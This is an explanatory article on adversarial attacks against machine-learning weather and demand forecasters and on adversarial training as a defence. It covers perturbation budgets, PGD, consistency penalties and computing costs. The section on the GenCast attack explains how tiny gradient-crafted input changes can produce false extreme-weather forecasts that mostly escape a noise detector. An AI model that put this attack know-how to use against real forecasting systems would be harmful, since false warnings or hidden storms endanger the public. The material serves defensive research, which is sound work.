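# Adversarial regularisation of learned forecasting models and its cost to forecast accuracy and confidence

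## How small changes to its input can mislead a learned forecast

Adversarial regularisation methods train a machine-learning model to react less to small, deliberate changes in its input. The best known, adversarial training, alters the training input at each step in whatever small way most harms the model's answer, then adjusts the model to bring its answer on the altered input closer to the right one. Other methods penalise the model for how far its output moves under the worst small alteration. Most research on such attacks concerns classifiers, which sort images or other inputs into categories. Forecasting models were studied later, and they are a more awkward case because small changes in today's data sometimes do mean a different future.

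### How a learned forecasting model works

A learned forecasting model predicts future values from past data using patterns found in training, without solving physical equations. For example, a model of hourly electricity demand in one city might take the last 24 readings as input and output the next one. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns the 24 readings into a set of internal numbers (its feature space) and then turns those into a forecast. In training, engineers run the formula over years of old readings, compare each output with the actual value, and adjust the parameters slightly to shrink the error. The parameters stay fixed after training. To forecast more than one hour ahead, the operator feeds each forecast back in as if it were a reading.

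Global weather models work the same way on a much larger input. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind model trained on 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid. The model takes two states of the atmosphere 12 hours apart and predicts the state 12 hours later. Each state includes temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at points a quarter of a degree apart, at the surface and at 13 levels above it. The model repeats this step 30 times to make a 15-day forecast, so an error in the first state passes through all 30 steps.

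Weather centres estimate the values at those grid points rather than measuring them directly. They use data assimilation, which blends observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and land stations with a short forecast made a few hours earlier. The learned model receives the result, called the analysis.

A learned model can depend closely on the character of its analysis, as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) found with its learned model, AIFS. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20% when the older AIFS was given a new version of the centre's analysis. According to ECMWF (2026), the new analysis was more accurate than the old one, but AIFS recovered only after engineers retrained it on the new data. The errors rose without any attack, because the inputs no longer resembled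 those in training.

The US National Hurricane Center began running AI models operationally in June 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP article in The Straits Times, reports that three-day forecasts from DeepMind's model are as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. The center's specialists still combine several learned and physical models before they issue a forecast, so one misled model would not necessarily lead to a wrong warning.

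### How forecasters score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so errors of 1° and 7° have an RMSE of 5°, although their plain average is 4°. Cells on a global grid get smaller towards the poles, so *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for learned weather models, also weights each cell by its area.

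Training a model to minimise RMSE can blur its forecasts. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error shows a storm at half strength in each place. Price and colleagues find this blurring in models trained on squared error, and it increases the further ahead the models forecast.

Forecast skill is accuracy relative to a simple reference, such as the long-run average for the date (the climatology) or the last observed value. A common skill score is 1 minus the model's root-mean-square error (RMSE) divided by the reference's. If the model's RMSE is 2° and climatology's is 4°, the score is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. A score of zero means the model is only as accurate as the reference.

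Many forecasts also include an estimate of their uncertainty. Weather centres use an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread indicates the uncertainty. If 10 of 50 forecasts show a hurricane hitting a city, the forecast probability is 20%. GenCast generates each forecast in its ensemble from different random noise.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so over 100 days a 90% interval should contain the outcome on about 90. Sharpness is how narrow the stated range is, so 18° to 22° is sharper than 10° to 30°. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that a forecaster should seek the sharpest forecasts that remain calibrated. They use a simulation to show that calibration alone is too weak a test, because a model's forecasts can become vaguer and still pass it.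 The simulation compares a forecaster who knows the current state of the atmosphere with one who ignores it and issues the climatology, the long-run distribution of outcomes, every day. Both pass the standard calibration check, but the informed forecaster's 90% interval is about 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's is about 4.7.

The spread–skill ratio is a quick test of an ensemble's calibration. It divides the ensemble's spread by the RMSE of its average. A well-calibrated ensemble scores about 1. A spread of 1° with an error of 2° gives 0.5, a sign of overconfidence. "Skill" here means the error, so lower skill is better. *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* (2026) also uses "skill" to mean an error, but measures it slightly differently.

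The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, rates calibration and sharpness together. In the form that *WeatherBench 2* gives,

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - Y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from forecast to outcome. The second gives credit for spread, so that a forecaster gains nothing by hiding doubt. Suppose three members forecast 18°, 20° and 22°, and the day brings 21°. Their average distance from the outcome is 1.67°, half the average gap between members is 1.33°, and the CRPS is 0.33°. A single forecast of 20° has no spread to credit and scores its plain error, 1°. Lower is better. By this score GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of the 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time that Price and colleagues tested, and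 its spread–skill ratios were usually close to 1.

All those results come from honest inputs.

### Why harmful alterations are easy to find

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered by a small amount to make the model's output badly wrong. The perturbation budget, written ε, is an assumption about the largest alteration the attacker can make and how its size is measured. One common rule limits the change to any single value. Another limits the sum of the squares of all the changes. The clean error is the error on unaltered inputs, and the attacked error is the error on inputs altered within the budget. If a model forecasts 20° for a day that turns out to be 21°, the clean error is 1°. If an alteration within the budget moves the forecast to 27°, the attacked error is 6°.

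An attacker can find such an alteration with the gradient, because trial and error would be hopeless with millions of inputs. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input value, and each slope is how much the output rises when that value rises a little. The attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and uses the slopes to change the inputs so that the error increases. Engineers use the same calculus in training, where they compute slopes with respect to the parameters and change those to reduce the error.

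For a small alteration $\delta$, the forecast changes by roughly

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the slope for input $i$. If no single value may move by more than ε, the largest possible rise comes from moving every value by the full ε in the direction of its slope's sign. Each input then contributes a little and all the contributions add up, to $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel. With $n$ inputs of equal slope, the deliberate alteration moves the forecast about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as a typical random one. For the 24 demand readings that is a factor of five. For a weather state of five million values it is more than 2,000. Real slopes are unequal and real models curve, so an attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, but the arithmetic explains why a model can shrug off ordinary measurement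 noise and still be easy to steer.

It also suggests the remedy, which is to make the model smoother. A smoother model's features and output change less when its input changes slightly, so an attacker has smaller slopes to add up.

FourCastNet is another learned weather model. Its developers added random noise to the starting conditions and found that the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the unaltered one. Instead of using random noise, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, used gradients to compute an alteration that would make the model's 24-hour forecast resemble the weather 120 hours ahead. The altered temperature forecast came closer to that target than to the true 24-hour temperatures. The comparison is rough, because averaging hides how far individual noisy forecasts strayed, and this first attack had no limit on its size. Later versions altered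 only the temperature field, or only a region over South America, and still reshaped the forecast there.

How much an attacker can do depends on what the attacker knows about the model. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard three categories. A white-box attacker knows the model's full design and parameters and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, and must either estimate the gradient from many queries or build a substitute model and hope that inputs that mislead the substitute also mislead the original. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

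### The attack on GenCast

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested a white-box attack on GenCast with an explicit and very small budget. They randomly chose 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and a date in 2022 for each. For each place, they tried to produce a false forecast of extreme wind, heat or rain by altering the model's input two days before that date. "Extreme" meant a departure from the seasonal norm beyond the 99th percentile of yearly maxima, averaged over the globe. They ran GenCast on a one-degree grid and took the median change across five ensemble members.

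The researchers measured each alteration against the background error, which is the difference between a short forecast and the analysis that follows it. This error gauges the uncertainty already present in the input. The alteration had to average zero for each variable, and its standard deviation could not exceed 0.25% of the background error's. They chose that limit as a cautious estimate of one satellite's influence among the roughly 100 that feed ECMWF's analysis. In the experiments, the percentages describe the size of the added noise, which covers the whole grid, although the abstract's reference to changing less than 0.1% of the measurements suggests that nearly all values stayed the same.

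| Forecast variable | Average alteration that produced an extreme forecast | Average change at the 0.25% ceiling | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed (12-hour average) | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | below 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

A rise of 30.7 metres per second is 111 km/h, comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. Misleading the forecast took somewhat smaller alterations for places near the equator than for places far from it, but every latitude was vulnerable within the ceiling.

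The detection rates come from a test that favours the defender. Imgrund and colleagues used a chi-square test for excess variance and assumed that natural error in the analysis has a constant, exactly known variance, which no weather centre can rely on. Two older attack methods, designed for image generators and robot controllers, needed so much more noise to reach the same thresholds that the test caught them in over 95% of cases, except for one method's temperature attacks (46%). The new attack escaped detection in about 97% of cases or more. These rates are for the smallest alteration that produced an extreme forecast, so the 3.07% detection rate for wind does not apply to the 30.7 m/s attack. The test also measures only the amount of noise. Imgrund and colleagues concede that a check for physical inconsistencies between variables might do better, because the attack did not have to obey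 the physical laws relating wind, pressure and temperature.

Altering the inputs two and a half days before the peak also hid real events in three historical cases. The forecast no longer showed Cyclone Amphan's rain (2020) in the target region, and the forecast track of Hurricane Katrina (2005) no longer led to New Orleans. In place of the European heat wave of 2006, the forecast showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a human forecaster would surely have questioned.

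The white-box assumption, that the attacker has the model's parameters, can be realistic for a working weather service. GenCast's parameters are public, ECMWF publishes AIFS, and Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announced the open release of its cyclone model in August 2026. Without the parameters, the attack is far harder, because at one forecast every 12 hours, even 1,000 queries to an operational system would take 500 days.

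The larger gap between the experiments and a real attack is that Imgrund and colleagues altered the finished analysis, whereas a real attacker could reach only the raw observations, which assimilation then blends with other data. They answer that they kept the alterations small enough to allow for this. But the attack's effect depends on the exact pattern of the alterations as well as their size, and the study does not show that false readings from one satellite could produce that pattern after assimilation. They also did not follow an attack through successive forecasts, each with fresh data, as a real attacker would have to. The experiments therefore establish that GenCast's forecasts are extremely sensitive to certain tiny changes in its input grid, but not whether anyone could cause those changes from outside.

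That sensitivity is a property of the trained model, and training can change it. A model trained on such altered inputs should be harder to mislead, although Imgrund and colleagues suspect that for weather this would require too much computing or reduce performance too much. An attacker exploits the same sensitivity that lets real observations shape the forecast. If training reduces it, how much accuracy and confidence does the forecast lose?

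## Choosing the tampering to defend against and training on it

Adversarial training protects a model against the kinds of alteration used in training, and often against little else. The engineer therefore first defines a perturbation set, which specifies the inputs an attacker could change, how many could change at once, and by how much. Every training update then searches this set for the most harmful alteration. The training is wasted if the set omits the real threat, and if the set is too broad, the model also learns to ignore genuine changes in the data.

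### Which inputs, how many and by how much

An attacker who broke into the data link of a city's demand forecaster could change all 24 of its readings. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) warn in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* that hackers could corrupt the public weather data that wind-power models often take as input. Imgrund and colleagues considered a kind of weather satellite that scans the whole Earth about every 12 hours, so an attacker who controlled one could alter the data at every grid point, though only slightly.

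Some attackers can distort a forecast without altering the series being forecast. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, studied models that forecast several related series together, such as the prices of different stocks. Their attacker leaves the target series alone and alters the recent history of a few others. In a test with ten electricity series, altering one of the other nine raised the forecast error for the target by 20%, and altering five raised it by 102%. Training only against tampering with the target's own history would not defend against this attack.

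There are several ways to measure the size of an alteration, and limits based on them allow quite different attacks. Suppose the demand model's forecast rises by 0.2 MW for each extra megawatt in any of the latest four readings, and by 0.02 MW for each extra megawatt in any of the other twenty. The table shows how far an attacker could push the forecast under each limit.

| Rule | What it limits | Example budget | Largest shift in the forecast |
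|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the change to any single value | 10 MW per reading | 12 MW |
| ℓ2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | 49 MW in total | 20 MW |
| ℓ0 | the number of values changed | 6 readings | unlimited |
| Mixed ℓ0 and ℓ∞ | the number of values and the change to each | 6 readings, 10 MW each | 8.4 MW |

The ℓ2 budget of 49 MW is just enough to move all 24 readings by 10 MW each. An attacker can do much more harm by using nearly all of it on the four readings that matter most, moving each by about 24 MW. An ℓ∞ limit suits broad, faint tampering and sensors with a known tolerance. An ℓ2 limit suits an attacker who must keep the total disturbance low but may concentrate it. A limit on the number of altered values suits tampering with a few hijacked meters, but it also needs a cap on how far each value can move.

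Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, use the mixed rule to test time-series foundation models, which are large models trained on data from many fields and then applied to new series without further training. For a history of $L$ values, their set is

$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_0 \le rL,\ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

where $r$ is the share of values that the attacker may change. Finding the most harmful subset is expensive, so they normally alter the latest values, which they found to be the most sensitive. That shortcut is reasonable in a test, but a model trained on it would see no tampering with older readings. And because $r$ is a share, a longer history gives the attacker more values to change. With half the values open to attack, lengthening the history from 128 to 512 steps raised the attacked error more than sevenfold.

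An attacker can also tamper with a reading that arrives after the model has issued a forecast. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) considers this case, with the new reading inflated or deflated by some percentage. The updated forecast should stay close to the old one for the hours that both cover. The natural budget for this tampering is the distance between the new reading and the value the model had predicted for it.

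### Tying the budget to noise and plausibility

A single budget in raw units doesn't work when the inputs have different units. An ε of 0.1 is a trivial change to a temperature of 290 kelvin, but it is ten times the total moisture in air that holds 0.01 kg of water vapour per kilogram. Engineers usually divide each variable by its standard deviation first, which puts the variables on one scale but ties each variable's budget to how much it varies over the years. An attacker who wants to hide needs to stay within the measurement noise, so a variable with a large seasonal swing and a precise sensor would get far too large a budget.

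Imgrund and colleagues instead scale the limit by noise, using the background error they estimated for each variable from one-step GenCast forecasts. If an alteration exceeds its limit, they shrink the whole field until its standard deviation is within the limit. This ℓ2 rule constrains each variable as a whole but doesn't cap individual values. On their grid of 65,160 points, an alteration concentrated at one point could reach about 64% of a typical background error while the field as a whole stayed within 0.25%. A defender worried about local tampering would have to add a cap on individual values.

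For series of very different scales, Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input. Switching from megawatts to kilowatts then multiplies the readings by a thousand but the allowed perturbation by a million, so the rule as written depends on the choice of units. Using the standard deviation instead would avoid this problem.

Plausibility constraints shrink the set further. Arif and colleagues, who confine their weather attack to one variable or region, also add penalties to the attacker's objective for extreme values and for abrupt jumps between neighbouring points. These penalties apply to the input and to each step of the forecast. Without the penalty on jumps, the alteration shows up on a map as an obvious patch. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) uses a wavelet transform to split the weather data into coarse and fine patterns in space and time, and limits the change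 to each kind of pattern separately. Constraints like these should make the defence less harmful to forecasts, because the model has fewer alterations to withstand, but they help only if a real attacker would have to obey them.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, replace the size limit with a detector. Their attacker may change the data by any amount that does not set off an alarm. They find such an attack by following the gradient until the detector's score crosses its threshold, then going back one step. For one customer's hourly electricity use, they set the threshold to give four or five false alarms a month. They report that training on these attacks made the model about 10% more robust than training with an ordinary size limit. But they measure robustness as forecast error divided by attack size, and the two models faced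 different attacks. The detector-trained model had an average error of 225 kW under an attack of size 634, and the other had 154 kW under an attack of size 397. The comparison therefore does not show which model would do better against the same attack, though it suggests the practical rule of training only against attacks the detector does not reliably catch.

### One step of adversarial training

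With the set $S$ fixed, adversarial training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an input from the training data, $y$ is the outcome that followed, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error measure, such as squared error. The inner maximum is the error under the worst alteration in the set. The outer minimum is over the model's parameters, so training looks for the parameters that give the smallest average worst-case error.

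Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large model, so researchers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the standard choice for image classifiers in 2017. Despite its name, PGD changes the input to increase the model's error. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of past inputs with known outcomes. Set the alteration δ to zero or to a random point within the budget.
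2. Run the model forward on the altered input and compute the error.
3. Run the calculation backward to find the slope of the error with respect to each input value. The parameters stay fixed.
4. Move each value of δ by a small amount α in the direction of its slope's sign.
5. Project δ back into the budget.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until the attack has taken K steps.
7. Keep δ fixed and run the model forward and backward once more, this time to find the slopes with respect to the parameters. Adjust the parameters to reduce the error.

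The projection in line 5 depends on the budget. It reduces any change larger than ε to exactly ε under an ℓ∞ rule, and shrinks the whole alteration in proportion under an ℓ2 rule. When only a few series may change, Liu and colleagues compute an attack on all of them and then keep only the series with the largest total alteration. After line 7 the engineer discards δ, because the worst alteration depends on the current parameters and will be different at the next update.

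Suppose a model with two inputs forecasts $1.2x_1 - 0.4x_2$, the inputs are 1.0 and 0.5, and the outcome is 0.9. The forecast is 1.0, so the clean error is 0.1. An attack takes two steps of size 0.06, with an ℓ∞ budget that lets each input change by at most 0.1. Because the forecast is too high, the attack pushes it higher by raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$. After one step the inputs are 1.06 and 0.44, and the error is 0.196. The second step would take them to 1.12 and 0.38, but projection back into the budget limits them to 1.10 and 0.40, where the error is 0.26. A parameter update with a learning rate of 0.1 then changes the coefficients to about 1.143 and −0.421, which reduces the error on the same altered input to 0.19.

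Ordinary adversarial training is biased when the output is a number, because it trains the model to predict the original input's outcome even where the altered input would have led to a different one. *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (2023) proves that it can therefore miss the true relationship however much data it has. The proposed correction first estimates the outcome for the altered input, then trains the model on that estimate.

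### Variants of the method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, takes a single step of full size ε. Because real models are nonlinear, it finds weaker alterations than PGD does, and training with it sometimes fails altogether.

A milder objective takes a weighted average of the errors on clean and attacked inputs, $(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),y)$. Training is ordinary at $\lambda = 0$ and fully adversarial at $\lambda = 1$, so an engineer can increase $\lambda$ gradually while monitoring the error on clean inputs.

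Consistency penalties separate the two aims more cleanly. TRADES, a 2019 method for classifiers, adds to the ordinary error a penalty on how far the predicted probabilities move under the worst alteration. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) writes out this objective with a weight β that sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. With squared differences in place of the classifier's measures, a version for forecasts is

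$$\big(f(x)-y\big)^2 + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)^2.$$

The first term compares the clean forecast with the outcome, and the second compares the altered forecast with the clean one. Other work develops such penalties for regression. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) treats vulnerability as numerical instability in the learned function and penalises that instability. *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024) derives a family of smooth losses for adversarial regression, building on the theory behind TRADES.

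*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) presents an older consistency penalty that takes less computation. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes the calculation, which starts with a tiny random change to the input, finds the gradient of the resulting change in output, and scales that gradient to length ε. The random change is necessary because without it the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero. PGD needs a random start for the same reason when it attacks a consistency penalty. The method uses no outcomes, which is a large advantage when people have to label images by hand but a smaller one in forecasting, where outcomes usually become known without any labelling.

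Latent adversarial training alters the model's features instead of its inputs. If $h$ is the part of the model that turns inputs into features and $g$ is the part that turns features into a forecast, the inner problem becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big).$$

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used latent adversarial training, which alters a model's internal features, to protect image and language models against kinds of attack that were absent from training. They chose which layer to alter by trial and clipped the altered features to the range seen in the current batch, to avoid states that no real data produces. In image classification, this gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than altering the inputs did. They also found that training on altered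 inputs could leave a model more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* (2020) also alters internal features, and combines this with a consistency penalty. Its stated reason for altering features is that small changes to the input limit how strong the training examples can be.

A budget is harder to choose in feature space because features have no physical units. An engineer can compare a budget of 0.2 kelvin with a thermometer's error, but has to tune a budget in feature space by experiment. Some altered features also correspond to no possible input, so part of the training may defend against changes that no attacker could cause.

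Training with any of these objectives can start from a finished model. Anand and Pappas first train their forecaster normally, then repeatedly attack 1,000 training windows, about 3% of the data, and fine-tune on the altered inputs with the true outcomes as targets. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) applies PGD fine-tuning to a small classifier that helps align equipment in a particle accelerator. Fine-tuning gave this classifier better clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training from scratch, although the comparison was informal and outside the main experiments. Most users of a large weather model could not afford to repeat its original training, so fine-tuning is their only realistic option.

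### What forecasting changes

A real attacker does not know the future, so cannot directly maximise the forecast's error. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure an attack by how far it moves the forecast from the model's clean forecast. During training, the defender knows the outcome and can use it to build a stronger attack. Suppose the clean forecast is 20°, the outcome is 21°, and an alteration can move the forecast by 6° either way. An attack that uses the outcome lowers the forecast to 14°, an error of 7°, whereas one that doesn't might raise it to 26°, an error of 5°.

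Whether the attacked error is measured against the actual outcome or only its predictable part matters little when the model is accurate and the attack is strong. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) defines the attacked error against the predictable part, which excludes the random part that nobody could have forecast. The average attacked error against the actual outcome exceeds this by at most the average size of the random part.

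Attackers may also want a particular false forecast. Heinrich and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which maximise error, from targeted attacks, which steer the forecast towards a chosen curve. Semi-targeted attacks fall between the two, doing as much damage as possible while keeping the forecast within chosen bounds, for instance to make it look believable. In principle, a model that withstands the worst alteration in the set withstands all three, but only on the error measure used in training. A global weather model's error is averaged over the whole planet, so a false hurricane over one city barely changes it. An untargeted attack on the global average will use the allowed alteration to cause errors elsewhere, so a defender worried about false local forecasts has to include attacks on single regions in the training.

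Rollouts raise a similar problem because the model feeds each forecast back in as input, so an alteration that looks harmless after one step may grow at every later one. Anand and Pappas show, for a linear version of their forecaster, that the bound on worst-case error grows exponentially with the length of the forecast if the feedback loop amplifies disturbances. Growth of 10% per step would multiply a disturbance by about 17 over the 30 steps of a 15-day GenCast forecast. Training against one-step attacks would miss most of this growth. Attacking a later forecast means running the gradient back through every step, which multiplies the computing time and requires storing or recomputing each step's intermediate results.

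A probabilistic forecast is a distribution, so the attacker must choose which statistic of it to change, such as the mean, the forecast for one particular hour, or the price of an option that depends on the whole path. The engineer computes the gradient by reparametrisation. To sample a forecast from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, the engineer draws $z$ from a standard normal distribution and computes $\mu(x)+\sigma(x)z$. With $z$ held fixed, the forecast is a differentiable function of the input $x$, so the engineer can compute a gradient for each draw and average over many draws.

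Training against attacks on the mean forecast can leave the spread undefended. Yoon and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a small change to the input may shift the whole predicted distribution for each hour only slightly. They measure this shift with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

Liu and colleagues avoid running a new attack for every input by training a second network, the generator, to produce the alterations. The two networks are trained alternately. The generator learns alterations that increase the forecaster's expected squared error, and the forecaster then learns to give the true outcomes high probability despite them. The generator is trained without information about which series a real attacker will target, so the engineer has to guess how many series it should alter.

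Diffusion models such as GenCast are the hardest case. GenCast starts each 12-hour forecast from random noise and refines it in 40 denoising steps, and running a gradient through all of them for several forecasts in a row takes too much computation to be practical. Imgrund and colleagues approximate the process with two denoising steps at randomly chosen noise levels, one high and one low. When they used a single level instead, as GenCast's own training does, the attack had only 59% of the two-step version's effect on wind and 34% of its effect on rain. An engineer who used a single level to save computing time would therefore train the model against much weaker attacks than it might face.

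### What the training costs in computing

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the model per update. PGD training needs one such pair for each of its K attack steps and another for the parameter update, so it takes roughly K + 1 times as much compute. The attack's backward passes can skip the parameter gradients, which saves a little.

| Method | Pairs of passes per update | With K = 10 |
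|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 |
| Virtual adversarial training | about 3 | about 3 |
| PGD on altered inputs only | K + 1 | 11 |
| PGD with a clean term or consistency penalty | about K + 2 | about 12 |
| Latent PGD, altering features a quarter of the way through | about 0.75K + 1 | about 8.5 |

Latent training takes less compute because the attack runs only through the layers after the altered one. In Casper and colleagues' image classifier, that layer was close to the output, so the attack steps took very little compute. In their language models, it was near the input, so the reduction was small.

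Adversarial fine-tuning takes less computation than repeating the full training adversarially because it uses fewer updates. If the original training took 100,000 updates, repeating it with seven-step PGD would take as much computation as 800,000 ordinary updates. Fine-tuning for 5,000 updates would take as much as 40,000 ordinary updates.

Imgrund and colleagues suspect that adversarial training would take too much computation, and the arithmetic for GenCast supports this. Their attack takes 50 steps, each running through four forecasts with two denoising steps per forecast, so altering one input takes 400 pairs of passes. An ordinary training update needs only one pair, because GenCast trains on single denoising steps. Using the full attack in training would therefore make each update take about 400 times as much computation. A three-step attack on a single denoising step would take only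 four times as much, but it would have both of the weaknesses just described, since it would ignore the rollout and use the poorer approximation.

### How the training goes wrong

If the budget is too large, it erases real differences between inputs. Suppose two past days had readings of 1.0 and 1.1 and quite different outcomes. With a budget of 0.05, an attacker can move both readings to 1.05, and the model has to give the same forecast for both days. Under squared error, its best forecast is the average of the two outcomes. As the budget grows, this happens to more pairs, and the forecasts move towards the long-run average. During training, the clean skill score then falls towards zero while clean and attacked error become nearly equal. A small gap between the two errors is not enough to show robustness, because a model that ignored its input would have no gap.

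Single-step training can collapse suddenly, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an image classifier trained with FGSM can lose nearly all its accuracy against PGD, often within one pass through the training data. Its accuracy on clean images does not fall, and its accuracy against FGSM rises, sometimes above its accuracy on clean images. The model has learned to handle alterations of exactly the size used in training, but the error surface between the clean and the altered input has become sharply curved. One classifier in the paper, trained at a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255, did well against FGSM alterations of 6 levels but badly against alterations of only 2.

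Regular tests with a multi-step attack, at several sizes up to the full budget, would expose this. Teymourian and colleagues also offer a warning sign that takes almost no extra computation. Each update already computes the gradient at the attack's starting point and can easily provide the gradient at the altered input. The two gradients point in similar directions while the loss surface is nearly flat, but their agreement drops sharply when the surface begins to curve. In one run this happened about 50 updates before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. Their remedy is to vary the step size at random and adapt its upper limit to the curvature. All of this evidence comes from classifiers, but the mechanism doesn't depend on categorical outputs, so a forecaster trained with FGSM needs the same checks.

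Multi-step attacks can also be too weak. If K times α is smaller than ε, an alteration that starts at zero can never reach the edge of the budget. Anand and Pappas found that a simple attack that used no gradients caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a very small step size. A model's design can also hide the gradient. TimeMoE, a foundation model that routes each input through a few of its many sub-networks, looked robust when Zhang and colleagues attacked it with PGD. A random search that used only the model's outputs did more damage on all eight datasets, and on one of them it raised the error by 80%, against 20% for PGD. The random search had far less information, so its success shows that PGD was failing to find the worst alterations. If an engineer trained such a model on PGD examples, its error under PGD would be low from the start and would not show whether the training had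 made it more robust.

Mismatched scales are easier to spot. The engineer can divide the average alteration in each variable by that variable's measurement noise and compare the results. If humidity is altered by fifty times its noise and temperature by only a hundredth of its noise, the model is learning to resist impossible humidity readings and gaining almost no protection against altered temperatures.

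## How the training smooths the model and why that costs accuracy

Adversarial training makes a forecast depend less on its inputs, which protects it from adversarial alterations but also weakens its response to genuine changes. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, algebra gives the exact size of both effects. Neural networks behave in roughly the same way when the alterations are small.

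### The linear case

Let the forecast be $w\cdot x$, the outcome $y$ and the clean error $r = y - w\cdot x$. An alteration $\delta$ changes the error to $r - w\cdot\delta$. The attacker does the most harm by giving $w\cdot\delta$ the opposite sign to $r$, so that their sizes add up. With an ℓ2 budget, the size of $w\cdot\delta$ cannot exceed $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An alteration in proportion to the weights reaches that limit, so the worst squared error is

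$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\big(y-w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\epsilon\|w\|_2\big)^2.$$

With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every input by the full ε, and $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, replaces $\|w\|_2$. For the earlier demand model, with four weights of 0.2 and twenty of 0.02, $\|w\|_1$ is 1.2 and $\|w\|_2$ is about 0.41. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in general, each way of measuring the alteration has a matching way of measuring the weights.

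Adversarial training of a linear model is therefore ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. Multiplying out the square gives

$$r^2 + 2\epsilon|r|\,\|w\| + \epsilon^2\|w\|^2.$$

The last term is the ridge regression penalty, which keeps the weights small. The middle term multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the error, so it penalises the weights more when the forecasts are worse.

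The type of budget affects which weights shrink. In the demand model, cutting any weight by 0.01 lowers $\|w\|_1$ by 0.01, so ℓ∞ training tends to drop the least useful inputs. Under an ℓ2 budget, the same small cut lowers the penalty ten times as much for a weight of 0.2 as for a weight of 0.02, so training reduces the large weights most and rarely sets any to zero. ℓ∞ training closely resembles the Lasso, a standard method for selecting inputs. On records of 442 diabetes patients, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the two methods gave almost indistinguishable weights.

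### A worked example

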